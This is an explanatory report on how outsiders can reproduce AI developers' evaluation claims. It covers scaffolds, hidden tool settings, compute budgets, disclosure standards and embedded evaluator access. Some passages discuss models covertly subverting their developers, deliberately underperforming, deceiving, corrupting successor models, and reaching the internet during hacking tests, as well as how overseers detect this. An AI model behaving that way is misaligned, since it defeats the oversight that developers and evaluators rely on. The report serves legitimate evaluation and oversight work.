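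The results weaken the case for testing claims about a model's tendencies in one standard set-up. In a capability test, a poor scaffold usually makes the score too low, so an evaluator knows the likely direction of the error. But in Gringras's tests the error went in both directions, depending on the model and the benchmark. A developer's claim that its model resists sycophancy should therefore name the scaffold and the form of the questions, and an outsider checking the claim should vary both.

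### Choosing between them

Running both kinds of test helps to explain a disagreement. Suppose a developer reports a score of 80% and the margin of error is small. If a close copy gives 79% and a standard set-up gives 70%, the claim is reproducible but depends on the developer's set-up. If both give 70%, the claim is in doubt. If the close copy gives 70% and the standard set-up gives 79%, the developer has probably left something out of its description, because the stated settings do not produce the reported score.

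An outsider with many claims to check may not have the resources to run both tests on each. One solution is to test every claim in the standard set-up, then closely copy the original set-up for the claims that fell short and for a random sample of those that matched. Without the random sample, developers would get a second chance after every bad result, while lucky matches would go unexamined.

Neither method is enough to check claims about limits, such as a model's inability to do something dangerous. A close copy may repeat the developer's weak elicitation, and a standard set-up may be weaker still, so the outsider has to build the strongest set-up the budget allows. The following table draws on OpenAI's advice for capabilities, comparisons and safeguards, and on Gringras's results for tendencies.

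| Claim | Main set-up | When to add another |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores N on a benchmark | Close copy | Add a standard set-up if readers will take the score as a guide to other uses |
| Model A outperforms model B | Standard set-up, preferably several scaffolds fixed in advance | Add close copies if the developer tested the two models in different scaffolds |
| The model can do X | Close copy of the set-up in which it succeeded | Add a standard set-up if the claim implies that ordinary users can get the same result |
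| The model cannot do X | The strongest set-up the outsider can build, with the developer's own as a minimum | Add a standard set-up to compare the model with earlier ones |
| The safeguards withstand attack Y | The strongest attack within a budget fixed in advance | Add a close copy of the developer's test if the attack succeeds, to see what that test missed |
| The model does not tend to do Z | The scaffold in which people use the model | Always add others, with different forms of question |
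| Training did not reward Z | None, because the evidence is in the training records | Never |

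## Recovering unpublished prompts, scaffolds and compute

To copy a developer's test closely, an outsider needs the developer's settings. Published descriptions often omit some of them, much as cancer papers omit details of their methods. But AI settings consist of text, software and numbers, so outsiders can sometimes work out the missing ones from other evidence.

### How much is missing

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what was supposedly the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which score to cite. One tester had used the benchmark's official scaffold and the other a custom one, and the official scaffold's version label had since been reassigned to different code.

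They then audited twelve well-known benchmark papers and their public code. Eight of the papers introduce benchmarks for agents, and four introduce older, static benchmarks, in which a model just answers each question. For each of five fields, a paper scored 1 if it disclosed the information, 0.5 if it disclosed part and 0 if it disclosed none. A paper's overall score is the plain average of the fields that apply to it.

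| Field | What a paper should state | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset of tasks, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling, number of attempts, run date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time, money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
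| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The audit required papers to disclose the tokens, money or time used to run the models, and none of the eight agent papers did. The AgentBench paper, which had the highest overall score of the eight (0.70), came closest by giving a rough number of model calls. Without one of the required figures, a reader can't tell whether an agent's score came from one attempt at each task or from a search through a thousand.

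The harness field, which static papers don't have, raises the agent papers' average from 0.36 to 0.38, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it partly explains why that average is lower than the static papers'. Uneven marking explains a little of the gap. The only static paper with full marks for cost got them for reporting the computing used for training, while the SWE-bench paper reported the same kind of figure and got zero. Marking both at zero would lower the static average to about 0.59, still well above the agent papers' 0.38.

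In this pilot study, a single auditor scored each paper once, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might change two or three of the marks. The auditor had to judge two of the agent papers from their abstracts and code alone. However, the auditor went to the original sources, which is an advantage over the database that Reuel and colleagues used.

The twelve papers introduce benchmarks, so they are only indirect evidence of what developers disclose in their system cards. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined how developers described their tests of chemical and biological knowledge in the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. None of the three developers fully described its elicitation,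 although these were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025. Reed and colleagues add that reports seem to have become more detailed over time.

### Reconstructing the tools of gpt-oss-20b

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It reported that the smaller model solved 60.7% of SWE-bench Verified at its highest reasoning effort. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not publish the scaffold and disclosed little about the tools, and that by March 2026 nobody had independently reproduced the scores that depend on them. These missing details could make a large difference. OpenAI reported 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, but the model scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

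Mavrin began with the logs of the leaderboard runs. In them, gpt-oss-120b had called a tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the scaffold had no such tool. Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, has a tool of that name for editing files, so Mavrin concluded that the model had learned to use apply_patch in training rather than hallucinating it. Mavrin added the Codex version to the scaffold and found that these failures stopped.

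The same idea could reveal other tools from training. The main steps were as follows.

1. Mavrin took 651 passages of reasoning from agent logs and gave them to the model without defining any tools. The model sometimes called tools anyway. The most common were container.exec, which runs commands (4.8% of cases), and print_tree, which lists files (3.4%).
2. More specific prompts showed which arguments each tool takes, such as a file path or a search term.
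3. Mavrin defined the tools and checked whether the model used them. When a prompt called for exploring a project, the share of responses that used print_tree rose from 29.4% to 98.6%.
4. Mavrin asked the model to list its file-browsing tools and compared the answers with the calls it had actually made. The model named more than 170 tools, most of them invented. It mentioned one called delete_file in 8.8% of answers, for example, but never called it.

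The comparison in the last step matters because a model's description of its own training is unreliable. Its calls are better evidence, though still indirect.

The chat format was the other obstacle. A model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format called Harmony, which also puts reasoning, tool calls and final answers in separate channels. Most software for running models uses another format, Chat Completions, and converting between the two can distort the model's output. Mavrin knew of no software that could define tools in Harmony, so he wrote a scaffold that reads and writes the format directly. OpenAI's documentation puts the tool definitions in the "developer" message, but the model called the tools reliably only when the definitions were in the "system" message.

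| Test | OpenAI's score (%) | Mavrin's score (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning effort | 60.7 | 60.4 | 56.2 to 64.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2 | 53.3 | 49.3 to 57.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), medium effort, with tools | 90.4 | 91.7 | 87.5 to 95.0 |

All three scores agree with OpenAI's. The intervals extend about 4 points either way, so some of the closeness is luck, but a scaffold with the wrong tools would probably have produced scores much further from OpenAI's.

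At high effort, the model's reasoning often exceeded the 131,072 tokens it could take in at once, and in those cases Mavrin restarted the task until the model reached a final answer. OpenAI may have done the same. If it did not, its set-up was better than Mavrin's in some other way, and the two scores match partly by coincidence. Mavrin also changed the tools and the format together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Mavrin did not re-run gpt-oss-120b. Given the 860 failed calls, the missing tools plausibly explain much of that model's 36-point gap, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

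Unlike someone copying a published set-up, an outsider reconstructing an unpublished one could keep adjusting it until the published score appears. Such a match would be weak evidence, because it might have appeared even if the original score was wrong. Mavrin chose the tools based on the model's calls rather than its score, so this method is less open to the objection than most. A safer procedure would be to settle the set-up on other tasks, publish it, and only then run the benchmark.

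### Could an outsider do this with closed weights?

Outsiders can use only part of Mavrin's method on a model they can't reach except through the developer's servers. They can still observe which tools the model uses well, as Gupta and colleagues did with GPT models. They can also read the code of Codex CLI, which is open source, although OpenAI may use a different scaffold for its published tests.

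The native format should be less of a problem because the developer's own servers handle the conversion, but the outsider still has to use the right interface. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses interface instead of Chat Completions. The developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test in which a model serves a simulated customer.

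Mavrin could control every token that went into the model and read every token that came out. With a closed model, the developer's software builds the final prompt and may add instructions that the outsider never sees, and the outsider may not see the model's full reasoning either. OpenAI gives evaluators such as METR and Apollo its models' reasoning traces where they need them to look for deception or evaluation awareness, but the public does not get the same access. Companies also sometimes release a new version of a model under an old name, so an outsider who worked out the tools in March might be testing a different model in June.

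Even with open weights, the method can recover only what training has left in the model. The tools and formats used in training leave traces in the model's behavior, but the number of attempts and the token limit do not, because the tester sets them after training.

### Other places where settings hide

Epoch AI runs many benchmarks itself and has measured how much several of the other settings matter.

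The prompt and temperature matter little on simple tests, so an outsider can usually manage without the exact prompt. Four common software packages for GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions on which Epoch AI's scores agreed with developers' own, differ in their instructions and use default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. When Epoch AI varied both settings for a gpt-oss model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. But with only 198 questions, a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it changed nothing.

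The scaffold matters much more. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. Zhang and colleagues cite a larger gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 68% on a small version of the benchmark in a scaffold made for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one. Liu and Han's warning about noise applies to small differences between scaffolds, but noise is unlikely to explain a 34-point gap.

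The environment, meaning the virtual machine or container in which an agent works, usually has little effect unless it is broken or lets the model cheat. But it can also change which tasks count. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on the other 23. To replicate the test closely, an outsider would need to know which tasks OpenAI left out.

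Scoring can hide a difference between models. In the system card for o3, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology troubleshooting test with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct choice. Reed and colleagues report that when SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The two versions also had slightly different questions, but the easier format may have concealed a real improvement in a dangerous area. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but readers had no indication of how much it mattered.

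An outsider who lacks the hardware to run an open-weight model also has to choose a company to run it. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same models through different providers and got different scores for every model it tried. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, and some enforced lower token limits than they advertised. In one case, a setting for reasoning effort got lost between an intermediary and Amazon's service, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Newly released models had more of these problems than established ones, which makes it harder to check a claim soon after release.

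Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment. It normally fixes such errors before publishing results, so a careful tester would see smaller differences. Even so, an outsider should check that the provider gives the expected score on a simple, well-established test before treating a low score as evidence against a developer.

### Several attempts and voting

A published score may also conceal how many times the model tried each task. Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a task in one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is therefore

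1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a task one time in five will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89).

The formula applies to a single task, so using a benchmark average for *p* can be misleading. A model might average 20% on each of three benchmarks with one attempt per task.

| How the model does on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts (%) |
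|---|---|
| It has a 20% chance on every task | 89 |
| It has a 40% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest | 50 |
| It always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest | 20 |

An outsider who gets 20% with one attempt per task therefore can't tell from that average whether ten attempts would explain a developer's 50%. They would have to run each task several times and look at the results for each one.

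How the tester chooses among the attempts also matters. If a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, somebody has to know which attempt was right. This is realistic when the user can check the answer, as a programmer can by running tests or an attacker can by seeing whether a break-in works, but less so when the user can't.

One alternative is majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer over many attempts. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. With enough attempts, the right answer will almost always be the most common, so the score on that question rises from 40% to nearly 100%. If the right answer comes up 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40%, voting lowers the score to nearly zero.

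Making many attempts at each task is harmless if the tester averages the results. Anthropic, for example, averaged 15 attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which made its estimate for Fable 5.1 more precise without raising the expected score. A developer should therefore state the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.

### Long token limits

A tester can also use compute for one long attempt, in which the model has time to explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. The evidence that this matters comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In its simulated attacks on computer networks, 100 million tokens gave results up to 59% better than 10 million, and AISI expects a larger budget to bring further improvement. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score as a lower bound, not as the model's limit, when performance is still rising at the largest budget.

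AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a similar result on shorter hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and the success rate grew by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model used fewer than 30 million tokens to finish The Last Ones, a network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An outsider who tested a claim about that attack with 10 million tokens would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do it.

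The token budget also changes estimates of how capable the best models are. AISI calculated that these models, given 2.5 million tokens per task, are 80% reliable on hacking tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours. Given 50 million tokens, they are 80% reliable on tasks that take a person roughly 14 hours.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this work to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. On the five benchmarks that did not involve hacking, they gave six of the models between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits, and let them submit up to 999 answers to a task. They ran the experiment both with and without telling the model whether each answer was correct. Larger budgets helped substantially on hacking, difficult mathematics and command-line work, and newer models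 generally got higher scores from them. But on a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark where McFadyen and colleagues tested them. Telling the model whether its answer was correct helped most on SWE-bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A developer who allows this feedback and doesn't mention it is therefore reporting the result of an easier test.

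An outsider who doesn't know the developer's budget can likewise run the test at several budgets. If the score reaches the published one at 20 million tokens, the claim is at least achievable, though the developer may have used fewer tokens and a better scaffold. If scores level off well below the published one, a longer attempt in that scaffold probably won't close the gap. The outsider should then look at the scaffold, the number of attempts or the model version.

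### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's o3 shows how a score can change when both the compute and the model differ. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that the unreleased o3 could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. After o3's release in April 2025, Gülen (2025) reported that Epoch AI had measured about 10%. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had attributed the original score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", but an outsider would have needed the actual settings to reproduce it.

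The two scores may also have come from different versions of FrontierMath, one with 180 problems and the other with 290, according to Epoch AI, quoted by BusinessGhana. The smaller o3-mini had a similar gap. OpenAI reported that the model solved 32% of the problems with a programming tool, while Epoch AI got 11% in its own scaffold. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI as suggesting that the cause could be a better scaffold, more compute or the different problems, and adding, "We lack full insight into their methods."

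ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, could say more about compute because it had tested the early version of o3 itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports a score of 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle, which was within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples per puzzle, which took 172 times as much compute. Because ARC Prize published both scores, readers could see how much the additional compute had raised the score.

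The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested in December. It had been adapted for chat and other products, and OpenAI told ARC Prize that it did not offer the compute available to the early version. The Decoder found that the released model performed well below the early one on the same puzzles. Even complete documentation would therefore not have let the public repeat the December tests, because outsiders could no longer use the model tested. This does not show that OpenAI's original scores were false.

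These scores are now only of historical interest. In 2026 McFadyen and colleagues tested newer models on FrontierMath with up to 10 million tokens, ten times the usual limit, and performance kept improving beyond 1 million. This makes it more plausible that compute explained part of the gap for o3, although they used only 12 of the problems. ARC Prize announced ARC Prize Verified, a scheme for verifying scores, in November 2025 and introduced a new benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026.

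### What developers should publish

Outsiders would have less to reconstruct if developers recorded their settings in a standard way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, written after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies and elsewhere. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement for half credit and a fuller one for full credit. On elicitation, the minimum is a description of the prompts, sampling method, tools and scaffold. Full credit also requires the limits on tokens or time, the sampling settings such as temperature, and, if possible, example prompts. The standard requires this information to be in the system card itself.

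Reed and colleagues used this standard to assess the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria in their comparison went unmet in all three reports. A developer can also satisfy every criterion with a badly designed test, because the standard covers only reporting. McCaslin and colleagues warn that even a very detailed report may not allow a re-run if the model version, the scaffold or the tasks are private.

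Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, want evaluators to report the circumstances of a test as well as its method: who carried it out, what access, time and computing they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these details, using a scale from 0 to 2. The average score was 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Details of access and resources matter most for a re-run, because an outsider who doesn't know how much computing the original testers had can't tell whether their own test is weaker.

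Some of the missing details would take almost no effort to record. The environment for an agent benchmark usually comes as a container, a package of software that should behave the same on any computer. Testers tend to identify it by a tag such as "latest", which its maintainers can later attach to different contents. A digest is a code calculated from the contents, so it changes if they do. None of the eight agent papers in the audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi included one. A run date is just as easy to record, and helps an outsider work out which version of a model a name referred to at the time.

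Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers, and concluded that automatic recording would help more than stricter peer review. They provide a template for a file that lists the settings, and small changes that make two open-source scaffolds write such a file after every run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes also recording changes to the scaffold during a run, which a list of starting settings would miss.

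Full logs are more useful still. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls for benchmark makers to release every action, observation, screenshot and tool result, each timestamped. An outsider could use such logs to count the attempts and tokens directly and see which tools the model had. Public logs also revealed the 860 failed calls by gpt-oss-120b.

In May 2026, nine months after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI published its own list of what third-party evaluation standards should require. The list includes the scaffold, the tools, the safeguards, and the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money. OpenAI makes an exception for security and confidentiality but doesn't specify which details the exception covers.

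### What developers have reason to withhold

McCaslin et al. and Reed et al. are more specific about which details could be dangerous to publish. The table draws on both, except for the row on logs, which follows from the same concerns.

| Detail | Danger in publishing it | What the developer can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of getting round safeguards | Attackers could reuse them | The number of methods and the hours spent on them |
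| Questions and answers about weapons | They may contain dangerous information | The number of questions and a redacted example |
| Prompts and scaffolds that bring out dangerous abilities | They could help attackers get the same performance | The general method, the token limit and the number of attempts |
| Full logs of dangerous tasks | They may contain a working attack or laboratory procedure | Counts of tokens, attempts and kinds of failure |

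Developers may also keep test questions private so that later models don't train on them and get inflated scores. Reed and colleagues think publishing a single example would carry little risk of this.

The security argument is much weaker for the model version, temperature, run date, container digest and rule for combining attempts, because an attacker would learn little from them. A token budget could reveal roughly how much compute a successful attack takes. But AISI publishes the budgets for its own hacking tests even though it is responsible for security, so a developer would need a particular reason to keep its budget secret.

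Some scaffolds are also commercially valuable, which is a legitimate reason to keep their code private. A developer should state whether it is withholding code for commercial or security reasons. For details that have to stay secret, McCaslin and colleagues would accept a statement from an independent body that has seen them in confidence.

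## Getting access to the model and the right to publish

Roper and colleagues needed nobody's permission to re-test a finding. They bought the drugs and cells from commercial suppliers, and the original researchers could not stop the experiments or hold back the results. Someone re-testing a claim about an AI model usually has to use the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can change, restrict or withdraw it. If the developer grants special access, the contract may also give it a say over what the outsider publishes.

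Open-weight models such as gpt-oss are an exception, since an outsider can keep a fixed copy.

### Testing through a public account

The simplest way to test a closed model is to open an ordinary paid account. The developer doesn't choose the tester and normally has no right to see the results before publication. But the tester can only test the model in the form offered to the public.

The model may change during a test, because developers sometimes put a new version behind an old name and often adjust the software around it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that such changes can make an accurate assessment misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. As a simple check, an outsider can ask the model the same questions at the start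 and end of a test. A clear difference in the scores would reveal a change, though a steady score wouldn't rule one out.

Safeguards can block the questions that a test depends on. Suppose a biology test has 100 questions, the safeguards block 30 of them, and the model answers 56 of the other 70 correctly. The score is 56% if blocked questions count as wrong and 80% if the tester leaves them out. Without safeguards, the model might score anything from 56% to 86%, depending on how many of the 30 it can answer. The result would therefore be consistent with a developer's claim that the model scores 75% without safeguards, but also with a claim of 60%.

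A tester with a public account must also accept the developer's terms of use. Those terms may forbid the requests needed to test safeguards, so the developer could close the account before the test is finished.

Some claims concern models that the public can't use. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise at that stage. A misaligned model might, for example, try to corrupt its successor. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to evaluate models at that stage itself, but an evaluator with only a public account can't test an unreleased model.

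### What each kind of access allows

Developers give some testers more access than the public gets. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside organisations received early versions of GPT-5 to test. Those working on hacking and biology tested the model both with and without its safeguards. Several could read its reasoning traces, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Where necessary, OpenAI agreed not to retain data from the tests, which helps keep private questions out of later training.

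| Access | What an outsider can check with it | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public account | Benchmark scores and safeguards of the released model | Unreleased models, and abilities that safeguards hide |
| Pre-release version | The same claims, before the developer decides on release | The released model, if the developer changes it after the test |
| Version with reduced safeguards | Dangerous abilities | How well the normal safeguards work |
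| Reasoning traces | Whether the model deceives, underperforms on purpose or suspects a test | Anything the model does not write down |
| Weights | Any test on a fixed copy, including further training to find the worst case | What the original training rewarded |
| Training records | Claims about what training rewarded | Anything the developer did not record or hand over |

Giving outsiders access to models with reduced safeguards carries risks. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during external hacking tests. In one case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, to match a real attacker's conditions, and had turned off the filters that block hacking requests. In another, a model reached the internet even though the testing company Irregular had meant to keep its tests isolated. A developer may therefore have a real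 safety reason to refuse such access, but it could also use safety as an excuse.

Repeating a whole training run would be far too expensive for most organisations, but an outsider can inspect one using its records. Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", in which an outsider examines the later stages of training. This includes reviewing checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the tasks and reward signals, the model's attempts at those tasks, and the developer's response to any warning signs. The outsider can also run new tests on the checkpoints.

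### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust.

At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced AI. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors would monitor the company continuously and could rule out any significant deception by it.

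This scale grades audits of systems and companies, so a re-run of a single benchmark score has no obvious place on it. But an outsider could usefully borrow the practice of listing the assumptions behind the test. For example, someone using a public account assumes that the developer serves the same model to every customer, while someone reading training records inside the company assumes that the records are complete.

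The proposal comes from the field that would benefit from it. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI models. All three organisations evaluate models professionally. The paper states that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

### Reviewing a method instead of re-running a test

Some tests are too demanding for outsiders even when they have access to the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to train the model further until it reached "High" capability in biology or hacking, a threshold in the company's own safety policy. It wanted to estimate the most a malicious user could achieve by doing the same. OpenAI then asked outside assessors to review the experiment rather than repeat it, because repeating it would have required infrastructure and expertise that few organisations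 outside the major AI companies have.

The review took several weeks. OpenAI gave the assessors records of the model's answers and details of the additional training, and collected their recommendations. It changed the final training process in response, published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the others.

This review resembles that of the eLife reviewers in the cancer biology project, who could improve an experiment before anyone knew the result. Reviewers can point out that a test is too weak or that its results don't support the conclusion. They are less likely to notice a fault that doesn't show up in the developer's records, because they have no second set of results for comparison. The review therefore supports OpenAI's choice of method, but it provides no new measurement of how dangerous the model could become.

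OpenAI's case is also unusual because the company later released the weights, so any organisation with enough money and skill can now attempt the same experiment without asking permission. For a closed model, a review may be the only outside check on such a claim, and the developer chooses the reviewers.

### From vague policies to promises of employee-like access

Developers' safety policies do little to guarantee outside checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Much better policies were already possible, since a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

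Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company has kept a promise worded that way. Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments, and a company may do more, or less, than its policy requires.

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access".

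Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and do no other significant business with the company. Their pay must not depend on what they find.
- Each company admits several evaluating organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
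- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may remove information only for a limited time, to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding does not depend on pleasing them.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

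Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a METR team in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, and says evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate.

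Accenture less clearly meets the Forum's first condition. It helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on what other business the two companies do together and on who pays for the evaluations.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of the terms, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

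| Evaluator | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, without payment from OpenAI |
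| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The METR assessment should therefore cover claims about training that outsiders can't test on a finished model. Goodfire's work is less like an independent check, since OpenAI's own staff will use most of the findings. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. He welcomes the pilots as a whole but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

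Transluce agrees that the access in its own pilot is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read raw reasoning traces and selected internal tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the people Transluce sends.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic had likewise written in September that there were no standards for access or reporting. But by then the AI Evaluator Forum had published a standard, AEF-1, and some evaluators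 had begun to use it, so companies have a starting point even though they have not agreed on a common standard.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. This would bring embedded evaluation closer to the Eve study, in which the statement to be tested came first. For its OpenAI pilot, Apollo has four claims to assess:

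1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion when OpenAI's staff used them.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect reasoning that leads to subversion.

In early December the two organisations clashed over how much access Apollo would get. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and objected to a public statement during negotiations. Nightingale sided with Apollo, judging the access too narrow to assess the claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo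 Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could still contradict the first claim by finding a reward for subversion in the part of training it sees, but it could not confirm the claim, because such a reward might be in another part. Checking the third claim would require logs of how OpenAI's staff used the models, which training records would not normally contain. But Apollo planned to work in two stages, and Chen referred only to initial access, so the scope may still widen. The talks were continuing on 5 December.

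### Who decides what readers see

If an outsider can run a test but can't publish the result, only the developer learns it. Suppose outsiders test ten claims and confirm six, and the developer blocks three of the four unfavourable results. Readers then see six confirmations in seven tests, or 86%, although the outsiders confirmed only 60% of the claims they tested.

Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 show that it had the power to block publication of some results. One excerpt requires testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and treats everything an unreleased model produces, along with any work based on it, as confidential. Another makes the contract's terms confidential too, so a tester might have been unable to explain the restrictions to readers. A third lets researchers publish noncommercial work on publicly available models without approval. OpenAI described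 its reviews as checks on confidentiality and accuracy, and several critical organisations, including METR and Apollo, published reports after going through them. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors regardless of their results, and some decline the money.

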